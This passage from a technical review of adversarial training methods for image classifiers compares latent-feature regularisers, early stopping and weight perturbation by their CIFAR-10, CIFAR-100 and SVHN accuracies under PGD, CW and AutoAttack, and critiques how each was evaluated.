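An adaptive attack is one designed for the particular defence it faces. Zhang and colleagues built theirs by adding the SCR penalty to the loss that the attack tries to raise. These are the accuracies of FS-SCR, in percent, under 20-step attacks:

| What the attack raises | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, CW | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, CW | SVHN, PGD | SVHN, CW |
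|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss | 76.45 | 75.42 | 48.87 | 38.90 | 70.24 | 64.62 |
| Plus 0.1 × penalty | 76.40 | 75.56 | 48.16 | 34.65 | 69.09 | 65.42 |
| Plus 0.5 × penalty | 77.99 | 75.55 | 48.49 | 36.68 | 69.07 | 66.76 |
| Plus 1 × penalty | 79.19 | 76.68 | 48.96 | 37.82 | 69.63 | 65.96 |
| Penalty alone | 80.69 | 80.81 | 52.63 | 48.96 | 69.15 | 66.89 |

They conclude that accuracy under the adaptive attacks is comparable to or higher than under ordinary ones. They argue that this is because the penalty has little to do with the decision boundary, so adding it weakens the attack. The CIFAR-10 results fit this, since accuracy mostly rises with the weight of the penalty.

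The results on the other datasets are less clear. On CIFAR-100, adding the penalty at a tenth of its full weight made the CW attack 4.25 points stronger. On SVHN, PGD did slightly more damage with the penalty alone than with the classification loss. Against a sound classifier, an attack that ignores the label shouldn't beat one that directly raises the loss, but this can happen when the loss gives misleading gradients.

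However, the last row casts doubt on these comparisons. PGD and CW use different classification losses, so they should be the same attack when that loss has zero weight. Yet their results differ by 3.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.3 on SVHN. Random starting points are unlikely to cause such large differences over an entire test set, so the attacks must have differed in some other way. Effects of one or two points in this table therefore mean little, and even the 4.25-point drop is uncertain.

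Adding the penalty to the attack's loss is a weak form of adaptation. SCR affects only training, so an attacker has no penalty to evade at test time and only needs to find inputs that the network misclassifies. A large penalty gradient can also override the part of the combined gradient that would have caused an error. A better adaptive attack would exploit the known weakness of the base method, for example by targeting each wrong class in turn, the approach that exposed feature scattering's weakness.

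### AutoAttack and later work

Zhang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with SCR added to plain adversarial training, TRADES and feature scattering. They report that SCR improved all three, but show the results only in a bar chart without numbers. Improving on feature scattering isn't enough to make FS-SCR a strong defence, because it would have to beat feature scattering by 7.4 points to match plain adversarial training and by 16.8 to match the early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues.

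Other results from Croce and Hein also give reason for caution. At this budget, they tested six deterministic CIFAR-10 networks with clean accuracy above 90%, and none kept more than 36.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Two of the networks used bilateral adversarial training, which perturbs labels as well as images and is one of the methods in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. The robust accuracy of these two networks fell from the reported 58.6% and 66.9% to 29.35% and 26.93%. FS-SCR has a clean accuracy of 92.70%, so a robust accuracy near 70% would have made it a striking exception in 2021. This doesn't prove that FS-SCR is weak, because more recent networks have achieved high clean and robust accuracy together.

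The same research group later revised the theory. Zhang, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Inter-feature Relationship Certifies Robust Generalization of Adversarial Training*, compare pairs of training images instead of comparing each image with a class mean. Their new bound contains the term

$$\big\|\big(f_\theta(x_i^{adv})-f_\theta(x_j^{adv})\big)-\big(f_\theta(x_i)-f_\theta(x_j)\big)\big\|_2^2 .$$

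Rearranging it gives $\|d_i-d_j\|_2^2$, the squared distance between the two images' feature shifts, so the term still measures spread among training images. A separate term, absent from the earlier theorem, allows for the possibility that attacks make the loss vary more among similar inputs, including unseen ones.

The new bound keeps the squared distance, but its proof redefines the constant in front, which previously limited how fast the loss could change. The constant is now the ratio of certain differences in loss to the squared distances, computed from the training images. The step from the loss differences to the squared distances is therefore true by definition. If the loss differences stay the same, halving all the distances makes the constant four times larger, so a smaller spread doesn't guarantee a smaller bound.

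The paper's main results are improvements of around 20% on CIFAR-10, 15% on CIFAR-100 and 29% on SVHN over plain adversarial training, again under 20-step PGD.

*Perturbation diversity certificates robust generalization* (Qian et al., 2024), another paper from the group, proves that more diverse perturbations can improve a bound on robust generalisation. This is compatible with SCR, because a network can train on varied attacks while learning to keep its features steady under all of them. SCR's second attack already searches for unusual shifts so that training can reduce them. The paper's experiments use attacks such as PGD and CW and include feature scattering among the baselines.

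There appears to be no independent replication of FS-SCR, and no published AutoAttack figure for it beyond the unlabelled bar from 2021.

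## Other ways to regularise latent features

Shift consistency regularisation constrains how attacks move the latent features of a class. Other methods constrain how the features of different images relate, match attacked features to clean ones, or change what the features represent. Most predate 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest. Their gains are usually small under AutoAttack, and few of the experiments measure the gap between training and test robustness.

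### Relations between images

*Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Zhong et al., 2019) used t-SNE to plot the latent features of attacked CIFAR-10 test images. When an undefended network mistook attacked trucks for birds, the trucks' features lay in the middle of the features of clean bird images. Adversarial training moved some of the trucks' features away, but most still lay among those of the birds.

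They therefore added a triplet loss to adversarial training. It compares an attacked image $x'_a$ with a clean image $x_p$ of the same class and a clean image $x_n$ of another class:

$$\big[D(h(x'_a),h(x_p)) - D(h(x'_a),h(x_n)) + \alpha\big]_+ .$$

Here $h$ gives the latent features, $D$ is 1 minus the absolute cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, and the plus sign sets negative values to 0. The loss is 0 once the attacked image is closer to its own class than to the other image by at least the margin $\alpha$.

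Suppose a clean cat's features point at 0 degrees, a clean truck's at 90 and an attacked cat's at 40. The attacked cat's features are then at a cosine distance of 0.234 from the clean cat's and 0.357 from the truck's, so with a margin of 0.2 the loss is 0.077. If training moves the attacked cat's features to 30 degrees, the distances become 0.134 and 0.5, and the loss is 0.

Unlike shift inconsistency, this loss depends on where attacked features end up, not on how far they moved. It therefore avoids the main flaw in Zhang and colleagues' theorem, which ignores where the features start. But it still applies only to training images.

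The choice of $x_n$ matters. A random image of another class is usually far away already, so it gives a loss of 0 and teaches the network nothing. Mao and colleagues instead used the closest wrong-class image in the batch. They tested both versions with 20-step PGD, first with one random start and then with 20:

| Training method | Clean | One start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 87.14% | 45.72% | 45.21% |
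| Triplet loss, random wrong-class image | 81.02% | 49.94% | 45.55% |
| Triplet loss, closest wrong-class image | 86.21% | 51.59% | 50.03% |

Once the attack had 20 starts, nearly all of the apparent gain with random images disappeared, while most of the gain with the closest images remained. AutoAttack later lowered the better network's accuracy to 47.41%, a modest drop that shows little sign of gradient masking. This accuracy is 3.4 points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' network (44.04%), but 6 points lower than that of Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network.

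*Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training* (2019) proposes a similar loss for the output of the last fully connected layer. The loss measures distance by the largest difference in any single entry, and can also be added to other defences as an extra penalty.

### Gram matrices

A Gram matrix covers a whole set of images, rather than the three in a triplet. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the inner product of the features of images $i$ and $j$. In *Improving Robust Generalization with Diverging Spanned Latent Space*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2024) penalise the difference between the Gram matrices of clean and attacked images. They derive an upper bound on robust error that tightens as this difference shrinks.

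Take two cats with clean features (1, 0) and two trucks with clean features (0, 1). Suppose an attack moves only the second cat, to (0.6, 0.8). The matrices before and after are

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G^{adv}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6&0&0\\0.6&1&0.8&0.8\\0&0.8&1&1\\0&0.8&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second cat's similarity to the first falls from 1 to 0.6, and its similarity to each truck rises from 0 to 0.8. The squared changes add up to 2.88. A classifier that picks the larger feature now misclassifies this cat as a truck.

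Older methods make the features of attacked images more similar within each class and less similar between classes. Dou and colleagues show that this approximately minimises the difference between the Gram matrices of clean and attacked features. The example suggests that this is because, when clean features already form tight, separate classes, making the attacked features do so too brings their Gram matrix close to that of the clean features.

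But the two matrices can be identical even when the attack succeeds on every image. If the attack gives both cats the features (0, 1) and both trucks the features (1, 0), all the inner products stay the same. Shift inconsistency is also 0, because the two cats move identically and so do the two trucks. In both cases, only the classification loss penalises the errors.

The full matrix would have 2.5 billion entries for 50,000 training images, so Dou and colleagues use a substitute called Subspace Diverging. It increases the difference between the volume that all the attacked features span and the volumes that subspaces of them span. If each subspace holds one class, this favours compact classes that point in different directions. In the example, the features of the two clean cats coincide, so they span an area of 0, while those of a cat and a truck span an area of 1. After the attack on the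 second cat, the two cats' features span an area of 0.8. Dou and colleagues report that the method improved advanced forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs.

*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) applies a similar idea to vision-language models, which match images with text. It takes three feature vectors for each image: one clean, one attacked, and one computed with perturbed weights. The penalty is $\sqrt{|\det G|}$, where $G$ is essentially their 3 by 3 Gram matrix. This is the volume of a slanted box whose edges are the three vectors.

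The volume is close to 0 when the three vectors are close together, as intended. But it is also close to 0 whenever any two of them coincide, so a small volume doesn't guarantee stable features. For example, if perturbing the weights leaves the features unchanged, an attack can turn the features by 90 degrees without increasing the volume.

### Relations within the training attack

Some methods change the attack used to create training images. The training attack in *Inter-feature Relationship Certifies Robust Generalization of Adversarial Training* raises the classification loss while preserving the relationships among the features of clean images. During the weight update, a penalty on the difference between clean and attacked feature correlations also helps preserve these relationships. The paper's main reported gains are against 20-step PGD attacks.

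Qian et al. argue that attacks based on labels push images towards the decision boundary. The attacked images then crowd into one part of the input space, and the network overfits to them. Their method uses more diverse perturbations, which are meant to cover the space more evenly.

### Matching attacked features to clean ones

Levi, Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning*, treat clean and attacked images as two domains, a term for data that come from different distributions. They attach a small domain classifier to the latent features and train it to tell clean images from attacked ones. They train the rest of the network to make that impossible, with the loss

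$$L_{clean} + \lambda L_{rob} - r\,\big(L^d_{clean}+L^d_{adv}\big).$$

$L_{clean}$ is the classification loss on clean images. $L_{rob}$ is either the classification loss on attacked images or a penalty on the difference between clean and attacked predictions, as in TRADES. The last two terms are the domain classifier's losses. The domain classifier learns to lower them, but a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of their gradient before it reaches the feature extractor, so the feature extractor learns to raise them. If the features contain no information about the domain, the domain classifier's best option is to give each domain a probability of one half, which makes each of its losses $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

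They justify this with a bound from domain adaptation, the study of how well a model trained on one kind of data works on another. It limits the expected loss on attacked images by a sum of terms that includes the discrepancy

$$\max_{h,h'}\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{clean}\,L(h(x),h'(x)) - \mathbb{E}_{adv}\,L(h(x),h'(x))\,\big| ,$$

where $h$ and $h'$ range over every classifier that the learner could choose. Levi and colleagues argue that making the features similar reduces this term. But it covers all those classifiers, whereas their method makes clean and attacked images similar only in the features of one network. The bound also compares clean data with attacked data, not training data with unseen data, so it doesn't address the robust generalisation gap directly.

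Their TRADES-like version reached 53.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 53.08% for TRADES, using a Wide ResNet with 34 layers and ten times the basic width (WRN-34-10). The lead was larger under 20-step PGD, at 58.43% to 56.60%. The other version, which applies the classification loss to attacked images, raised clean accuracy to 89.59% but reached only 49.85% under AutoAttack. The gain was larger on SVHN, where a ResNet-18 reached 51.00% under AutoAttack, compared with 45.25% for plain adversarial training.

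They also plotted five latent features on test images and found that attacks hardly changed them. But attacks must still have changed the features of many images, because their TRADES-like network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell 31.5 points under AutoAttack, from 85.25% on clean images. The plots may not show this because five features are a small sample, and averages can stay the same when a feature rises on some images and falls on others.

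A domain classifier has the same limitation. If an attack gives cats the features of trucks and trucks the features of cats, the overall distribution of features doesn't change, so the classifier can't detect the attack.

### Matching class by class

Yin, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Push Stricter to Decide Better*, address this with a discriminator that also predicts the class. For CIFAR-10 it has 20 outputs, one for each combination of class and domain. The network tries to make every attacked image look like a clean image of the correct class by lowering

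$$-\sum_i \log P(\text{clean},\, y_i \mid F(x_i+\delta_i)),$$

where $F$ gives the latent features and $P$ is the discriminator's probability. After the swap, an attacked cat looks like a clean truck, so this loss is high.

Each summand of the term equals $-\log P(y_i) - \log P(\text{clean}\mid y_i)$, and the first part is an ordinary classification loss with the discriminator as a second classifier. Any improvement could therefore come from this extra training signal instead of from matching the domains. Training with a second classifier but no domain labels would separate the two effects.

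The method reached 52.13% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-34-10. Plain adversarial training, the baseline, reached only 32.36%, although the same network reached 48.63% under 50-step PGD. Levi and colleagues measured 51.52% under AutoAttack for plain adversarial training with this architecture, so the low baseline greatly exaggerates the gain.

The comparison with an ordinary two-way discriminator is also doubtful. Five of the accuracies that Yin, Xie and colleagues list for it are identical to those Levi and colleagues reported for their version with the classification loss. Three of the five are for CIFAR-100, including 23.51% under AutoAttack. Levi and colleagues obtained these three with a ResNet-18, but Yin, Xie and colleagues present them as WRN-34-10 results. If they took the figures from the earlier work, the class-conditional method's lead on CIFAR-100 (27.87% against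 23.51%) may be partly due to a larger network.

### Latent distributions and altered test images

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Model Robustness with Latent Distribution Locally and Globally*, use a discriminator to create the attacks as well. Their method, ATLD, extends feature scattering from a single batch to the whole data distribution. It solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[l(f_\theta(x^{adv}),y)\big] + D_f(P^*_\theta\,\|\,Q_\theta), \qquad P^*_\theta = \arg\max_{P_\theta} D_f(P_\theta\,\|\,Q_\theta).$$

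$Q_\theta$ is the distribution of clean latent features, $P_\theta$ is a distribution that some allowed attack could produce, and $D_f$ measures how different they are. The attack makes the features as different as possible from clean ones without using labels. The network then learns to classify the attacked images and to remove the difference between their features and clean ones. In practice, the discriminator estimates $D_f$ from how well it separates the two sets of features.

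At test time, ATLD also perturbs each image before classifying it, so that the discriminator scores it as more like a clean image. The perturbation stays within the same budget as an attacker's. With this step, ATLD reached 79.48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD and 70.49% under AutoAttack.

These figures aren't comparable with those of an ordinary network, because an attack on the classifier alone doesn't account for the correction, which may undo much of the attack's effect. Qian and colleagues also tried attacks that raise both the classification loss and the discriminator's loss, and report that robustness stayed high. A more reliable test would optimise the attack through the entire procedure, including the search for the correction.

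The reported attacks appear to have been too weak. On SVHN, ATLD classified 85.85% of clean images correctly but 89.07% of images attacked with FGSM. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker may leave an image unchanged. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy fell from 49.77% under 100-step CW to 31.09% under AutoAttack. ATLD also uses the same strong label smoothing as feature scattering, and this smoothing can mislead gradient attacks.

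### Separating confused features

In *Mitigating Feature Gap for Adversarial Robustness by Feature Disentanglement* (2025), Zhou, Zhou and colleagues take a network trained on clean images and fine-tune it on attacked ones for 20 epochs. They found that with three existing fine-tuning methods, the distance between clean and attacked latent features tended to grow. They attribute this to features that the attack confuses, and try to separate these from the useful ones.

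Two linear layers turn the attacked image's latent features into vectors $f_1$ and $f_2$. The total loss is

$$\alpha L_{CE}(\omega f_2,y') - \beta D(f_1,f_2) + L_{CE}(\omega f_1,y) + \gamma D(f_1,f_{nat}),$$

where $\omega$ is the final classification layer and $D$ is 1 minus the cosine of the angle.

- The first term trains the layer behind $f_2$ to predict $y'$, the most likely wrong class, so that $f_2$ captures the confused features.
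- The second pushes $f_1$ away from $f_2$.
- The third trains the network to classify the image correctly from $f_1$.
- The fourth pulls $f_1$ towards $f_{nat}$, the clean image's features in the original network.

After training, the program discards $f_2$ and merges the layer behind $f_1$ into the final layer, so the finished network is no larger than before.

On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the method raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned ResNet-18 from 45.48% to 47.40%, and that of a WRN-34-10 from 48.49% to 51.62%. For the ResNet-18, separating the features without the fourth term gave 46.88%, and using the fourth term without separating the features gave 46.81%. Each part alone achieved most of the combined gain, which suggests that their effects overlap.

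The separation is also incomplete. On CIFAR-100, $f_2$ alone classified 58.17% of clean images correctly, compared with 65.69% for $f_1$, so the supposedly confused features still contained most of the class information. Zhou and colleagues suggest that small images and many classes make the separation harder.

Their measurements don't support a simple link between feature distance and robustness. A rival method, ARREST, had a distance of 0.453, almost twice the 0.236 of plain fine-tuning. Yet with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ARREST was slightly more accurate under AutoAttack (46.23% versus 45.48%). The distance also depends on the scale of the features.

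Researchers have continued to align attacked features with clean ones in vision-language models. *Robustifying Zero Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment* (Dong, 2025) aligns whole subspaces of these features instead of matching each image separately. This is meant to cover image variations missing from the training set.

### A wider attribution span

A method can also change which parts of an image the network uses, instead of making attacked features resemble clean ones. *AGAIN* (Yin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that adversarially trained networks generalise poorly because they concentrate on too little of the image. It uses class activation mapping, which weights each feature map by its importance to a class and adds the maps up to score each position in the image. It defines the attribution span as the share of positions that score more than half the maximum.

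On CIFAR-10, the average span of a ResNet-18 was 54.86% after ordinary training and 51.80% after adversarial training. Deleting the regions where the two networks' spans differed reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 100% to 84.4% on clean images it had classified correctly, and from 76.9% to 72.3% on attacked versions. The paper concludes that these regions matter for clean accuracy but hardly affect robustness.

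This is weak evidence about the robust generalisation gap. The difference in span is only 3 points, and it is between two training methods, not between training and test images. If the missing regions hardly affect accuracy under attack, it is also unclear why restoring them should improve robustness.

AGAIN adds a second linear classifier near the end of the network and uses its weights to rescale the feature maps $A$:

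$$\hat A = \alpha\, A\cdot W^{y} + (1-\alpha)\, A\cdot W^{y'} .$$

$W^y$ holds the weights for the correct class, $W^{y'}$ holds those for a label taken at random from the same batch, and $\alpha$ is 0.6. Suppose two features both equal 2. The first has weight 1 only for "automobile", and the second has weight 1 only for "truck". For an automobile paired with the label "truck", the rescaled features are 1.2 and 0.8. Using the correct label alone would give 2 and 0, so the mixture keeps the second feature from being zeroed out. AGAIN also mixes the means and standard deviations of feature maps from different images. Its loss adds the classification losses of the main and second classifiers on attacked images.

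At test time, the weights come from the class that the second classifier predicts. This prediction can change abruptly, which may make the network harder to attack with gradients. Yin, Yao and colleagues included the second classifier's loss in their attacks, but the results still depend heavily on the attack. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10 for a WRN-34-10 that also perturbs its weights during training:

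| Method | Clean | PGD-50 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight perturbation | 84.12% | 57.84% | 56.08% | 53.19% |
| Weight perturbation with AGAIN | 90.31% | 62.29% | 68.13% | 53.59% |

The gain is 12 points under CW but only 0.4 points under AutoAttack. The paper attributes the large CW gain to more compact and separate classes, which should make attacks on the margin harder. That would be a real benefit only if the boundary were equally hard to cross with other attacks, and with AutoAttack it wasn't. The 6-point rise in clean accuracy is the clearer improvement.

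### Features that change with the input

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, a study from April 2026, question whether attacked and clean images should have the same features at all. They think a network's predictions should stay the same under attack while its features reflect the change in the image. If $x'$ is the attacked version of $x$ and $\Delta$ is the perturbation, then every hidden layer $h$ should satisfy

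$$h(x+\mu\Delta)-h(x) = \mu\,\big(h(x')-h(x)\big), \qquad 0\le\mu\le 1 .$$

If the full attack moves a feature from 3 to 1, half the attack should move it to 2.

This condition rules out irregular feature movement but doesn't limit how far features move, so it doesn't guarantee robustness. A linear classifier satisfies it exactly, even if tiny perturbations change its answers. A network whose features don't react to the attack at all also satisfies it.

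Their motivation comes from an experiment on images near the decision boundary, defined as correctly classified images that an attack can defeat with less than a tenth of the usual budget. Reducing the perturbation of these images during training barely affected robustness, and it improved clean accuracy when the perturbation size was suitable. Reducing it for the other images greatly weakened robustness. Wang and colleagues infer that the network can't learn useful patterns from strongly perturbed boundary images. But there may be fewer boundary images than other images, and changing how a small group is perturbed would have little effect on robustness whatever the network learns from it.

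Their regulariser works with two augmented versions of an image, $u$ and $v$, such as different crops, and their attacked versions $u'$ and $v'$. It penalises the difference between

$$f\big(\lambda u'+(1-\lambda)v'\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda f(u)+(1-\lambda)f(v),$$

where $f$ gives the network's predictions and $\lambda$ sets the mixture. This extends earlier work on consistency across augmentations from pairs of images to the points between them.

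They prove that, as the budget shrinks to 0, the penalty acts on the network's derivatives. The weight on the $k$-th derivative is $(\hat\lambda-\hat\lambda^k)/k!$, with $\hat\lambda=1-\lambda$. For an equal mixture, this is 0.125 for the second derivative and 0.0625 for the third. The first derivative always has weight 0, so the penalty discourages curvature but allows steep linear changes, which matches the definition.

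At a realistic budget, the penalty behaves differently. If the two augmentations are identical and receive the same perturbation, the penalty compares $f(u')$ with $f(u)$, which only pulls the attacked prediction towards the clean one. It also acts on predictions, so it constrains hidden layers only indirectly. The experiments therefore don't show that the benefit comes from latent features moving proportionally.

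The gains are modest but persist under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues' method raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 from 50.96% with plain adversarial training to 51.76%. Adding it to ReBAT, a strong existing method, raised the robust accuracy of a PreActResNet-18 (a variant of ResNet-18) from 50.72% to 51.65%. Clean accuracy also rose, by 0.05 and 0.67 points respectively. Wang and colleagues aimed to reduce the conflict between clean and robust accuracy rather than the gap between training and test robustness.

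### Aims that conflict

Wang and colleagues want latent features to change with the input, while Levi and colleagues want them to stay the same. A network could partly meet both aims if its features changed slightly and in proportion to the perturbation. But if the best networks turned out to have large, regular feature shifts, making attacked features indistinguishable from clean ones would be the wrong goal.

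The methods also take opposite approaches to features that several classes share. If an attacked automobile lies close to a clean truck, the triplet loss pushes them apart, which discourages the network from relying on wheels. AGAIN mixes in the weights of another class, so it can preserve that feature. Wei and colleagues found that networks lost shared features late in training as their test robustness fell. This finding supports AGAIN's approach, but the evidence is only correlational, and the triplet loss did improve robustness under AutoAttack.

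Third, concentrating feature shifts conflicts with diversifying perturbations. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to dispersed features, but varied perturbations can make features more dispersed. If a feature is the brightness of one pixel, darkening that pixel in half of the cat images and brightening it in the other half shifts the feature less consistently than darkening it in all of them. The network can learn to ignore the pixel, but until it does, training on more varied attacks increases the inconsistency. If such training still narrows the gap, inconsistency on attacked training images is a poor predictor of how well robustness generalises.

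Diversity also seems to conflict with Tian and Mao's account, which associates more dispersed perturbations with attacked images that are harder to learn from. The difference may lie in timing or in the kind of variation. Tian and Mao measured how much an attack varies around one image, whereas a training method could also vary its perturbations between images. Measuring local dispersion in a network trained for diversity would show whether the two accounts disagree.

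### Gains under AutoAttack

The table lists CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent, at a budget of 8/255 or very close to it. The last column shows AutoAttack accuracy for the method each group built on or compared with.

| Method | Year | Architecture | Weaker attack | AutoAttack | Comparison under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues, triplet loss | 2019 | Wide ResNet | 50.03 (PGD-20, 20 starts) | 47.41 | 44.04 (plain adversarial training) |
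| Levi and colleagues, domain classifier | 2021 | WRN-34-10 | 58.43 (PGD-20) | 53.75 | 53.08 (TRADES) |
| The same with weight perturbation | 2021 | WRN-34-10 | 61.10 (PGD-20) | 56.78 | 56.17 (TRADES with weight perturbation) |
| Yin, Xie and colleagues, class-conditional discriminator | 2021 | WRN-34-10 | 55.18 (PGD-20) | 52.13 | 32.36 (plain adversarial training) |
| Qian and colleagues, ATLD with altered test images | 2021 | Wide ResNet | 79.48 (PGD-20) | 70.49 | 36.64 (feature scattering) |
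| Yin, Yao and colleagues, AGAIN with weight perturbation | 2023 | WRN-34-10 | 68.13 (CW) | 53.59 | 53.19 (weight perturbation) |
| Zhou and colleagues, disentanglement | 2025 | WRN-34-10 | 56.12 (PGD-20) | 51.62 | 48.49 (plain fine-tuning) |
| Wang and colleagues, Robust Alignment | 2026 | WRN-28-10 | 57.64 (PGD-100) | 51.76 | 50.96 (plain adversarial training) |
| The same with ReBAT | 2026 | PreActResNet-18 | – | 51.65 | 50.72 (ReBAT) |

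The gains range from 0.4 to 3.4 points, excluding the class-conditional discriminator, which has an implausibly weak baseline, and ATLD, which alters its test images. The two largest of these gains, from the triplet loss and disentanglement, are over plain adversarial training and plain fine-tuning. Methods that start from a stronger base gain less than a point.

AGAIN shows the same pattern on a ResNet-18. It raised AutoAttack accuracy by 7.6 points when added to plain adversarial training, from 41.69% to 49.31%, but by only 2.5 points when added to weight perturbation, from 49.40% to 51.89%. This may be because latent regularisers and other remedies both keep a network from fitting its attacked training images too closely, so their benefits overlap.

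Even the 2025 and 2026 results are far below the 75.28% of the leading RobustBench model. They come from smaller networks or training that used less compute, so they are better evidence of the added penalty's effect than of how robust a network can become.

### Which experiments measure the gap

Most of these groups rely on test accuracy, which alone can't show whether the gap between robust training and test accuracy has changed. If a regulariser raises robust test accuracy from 53% to 54% and leaves robust training accuracy at 80%, the gap narrows by 1 percentage point. If robust training accuracy instead rises to 83%, the gap widens by 2 points, even though the network has become more robust.

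Yin, Yao and colleagues compare the robust gap across nine methods on CIFAR-10. AGAIN had a smaller gap than plain adversarial training and maintained or improved training accuracy. Weight perturbation and some other methods had smaller gaps than AGAIN, but with lower training accuracy. Adding AGAIN to weight perturbation narrowed the gap further. The gaps are more informative than test accuracies alone, but the result depends on the attack. If the comparison used PGD or CW, AutoAttack might give a different result, as it did for AGAIN's test accuracy.

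The published feature measurements don't fill this gap either. Levi and colleagues compare clean and attacked features on test images, while Zhou and colleagues track the distance between them during fine-tuning. Reporting both that distance and robust accuracy under AutoAttack for training and test images would show whether these regularisers make features more stable on new images or only on training images.

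## Remedies that work on data, weights and stopping time

Latent regularisers have to be judged against remedies that do not rely on a theory of latent features. One can stop training earlier, train the network to tolerate changes to its weights, vary the training images more, or add new ones. All of these can narrow the robust generalisation gap, but some do so largely by making the network less robust on its training images.

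### Early stopping

Early stopping keeps the checkpoint that was most robust on images held out from training. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, attacked them throughout training and kept the checkpoint that misclassified the fewest. A PreActResNet-18 chosen this way had a robust test error of 46.9%. The best checkpoint, which they could identify only by looking at the test set, had 46.7%.

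A thousand held-out images are enough to choose when to stop training, because the late loss of robustness is much larger than the sampling error. At a robust error near 47%, an estimate from 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, while this network typically loses about 8 points of robust accuracy by the end of training. Attacking the held-out images after every epoch adds about 2% to the computation, but stopping soon after the first cut in the learning rate can save almost half the run.

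Early stopping accounted for much of the apparent progress in the field. The published robust error for TRADES, 43.4%, came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of plain adversarial training in the same way, with the same architecture and attack, its error was 42.3%. They also trained networks to the end with penalties on large weights, with Cutout (which masks a patch of each image) and with mixup (which blends pairs of images and their labels). None of these matched early stopping, with final errors between 48.8% and 55.2%.

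A remedy can narrow the gap between robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy by lowering the first, raising the second, or both. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020), a PreActResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs had a robust accuracy of 84% on training images and 43% on test images. Around epoch 100, where early stopping would have kept the model, the figures were about 60% and 53%. Early stopping would therefore have narrowed the gap from 41 points to about 7, with about 24 of those 34 points coming from lower training accuracy and 10 from higher test accuracy.

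### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu and colleagues argue that early stopping wastes the second half of training. Their own method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), lets training continue but attacks the weights as well as the images. It solves

$$\min_w \max_v \; \rho(w+v), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma\,\|w_l\| \text{ in every layer } l ,$$

where $\rho$ is the average loss on attacked images, $w$ the weights and $v$ a change to them. One update goes as follows:

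1. Attack a batch of images with ten PGD steps at the current weights.
2. Hold the attacked images fixed and take one gradient step on the weights that raises their average loss, within the limit set by $\gamma$. This gives $w+v$.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at $w+v$, but apply it to the original weights $w$.

Suppose a network has a single weight of 1, where the gradient of the loss is 2. With $\gamma=0.005$, the second step raises the weight to 1.005. If the loss has a curvature of 100, the gradient there is 2.5. At a learning rate of 0.01, AWP moves the original weight to 0.975, whereas ordinary training would move it to 0.98. If the curvature were 0, the two updates would be identical.

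The limit on $v$ scales with the size of each layer's weights. Multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 often leaves a network's answers unchanged, and because the limit scales with the weights, the permitted perturbations stay equivalent too. Zhang and colleagues' shift inconsistency can change under the same rescaling.

These are the robust test accuracies (%) of a PreActResNet-18 under 20-step PGD:

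| Dataset | Best, without AWP | Best, with AWP | Last, without AWP | Last, with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.79 | 55.39 | 44.44 | 54.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.22 | 30.71 | 20.82 | 30.28 |
| SVHN | 53.36 | 59.12 | 44.49 | 55.87 |

On CIFAR-10, AWP gained 10.3 points at the end of training but only 2.6 over the best checkpoint. Early stopping therefore provides most of the same benefit, and *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise attributes AWP's gain mainly to suppressing robust overfitting. The remaining improvement persists under AutoAttack, where AWP raised the accuracy of a WRN-34-10 from 52.60% to 54.04% with plain adversarial training and from 53.08% to 56.17% with TRADES. AWP adds about 8% to training time.

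The direction of the weight change matters, since random changes had to be about 200 times larger than AWP's to flatten the loss as much, and at that size they made the network hard to train. Size also matters, since at $\gamma=0.02$ Wu and colleagues got the flattest loss and the smallest gap between robust accuracy on training and test images, but both accuracies fell.

AWP's success doesn't settle whether flatness causes good generalisation, since flatness was a poor guide to which trained networks generalised better in the comparison by Kim and colleagues. AWP may work simply because adversarially perturbing a network's weights throughout training keeps it from fitting individual images as closely.

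### Weight correlation

*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) derives a penalty from a bound that involves correlations between weights. The bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which studies a network by adding random noise to its trained weights. A network that still works with this noise can't depend on the weights' exact values, which limits how much it can have memorised.

Earlier bounds of this kind used independent noise for every weight. Jin and colleagues allow the noise to be correlated. Without constants and a logarithmic term, robust test error exceeds robust training error, measured with a safety margin $a$, by at most

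$$\sqrt{\frac{-\sum_l \ln\det R_l + (B+\epsilon)^2\,\Phi}{a^2 m}} .$$

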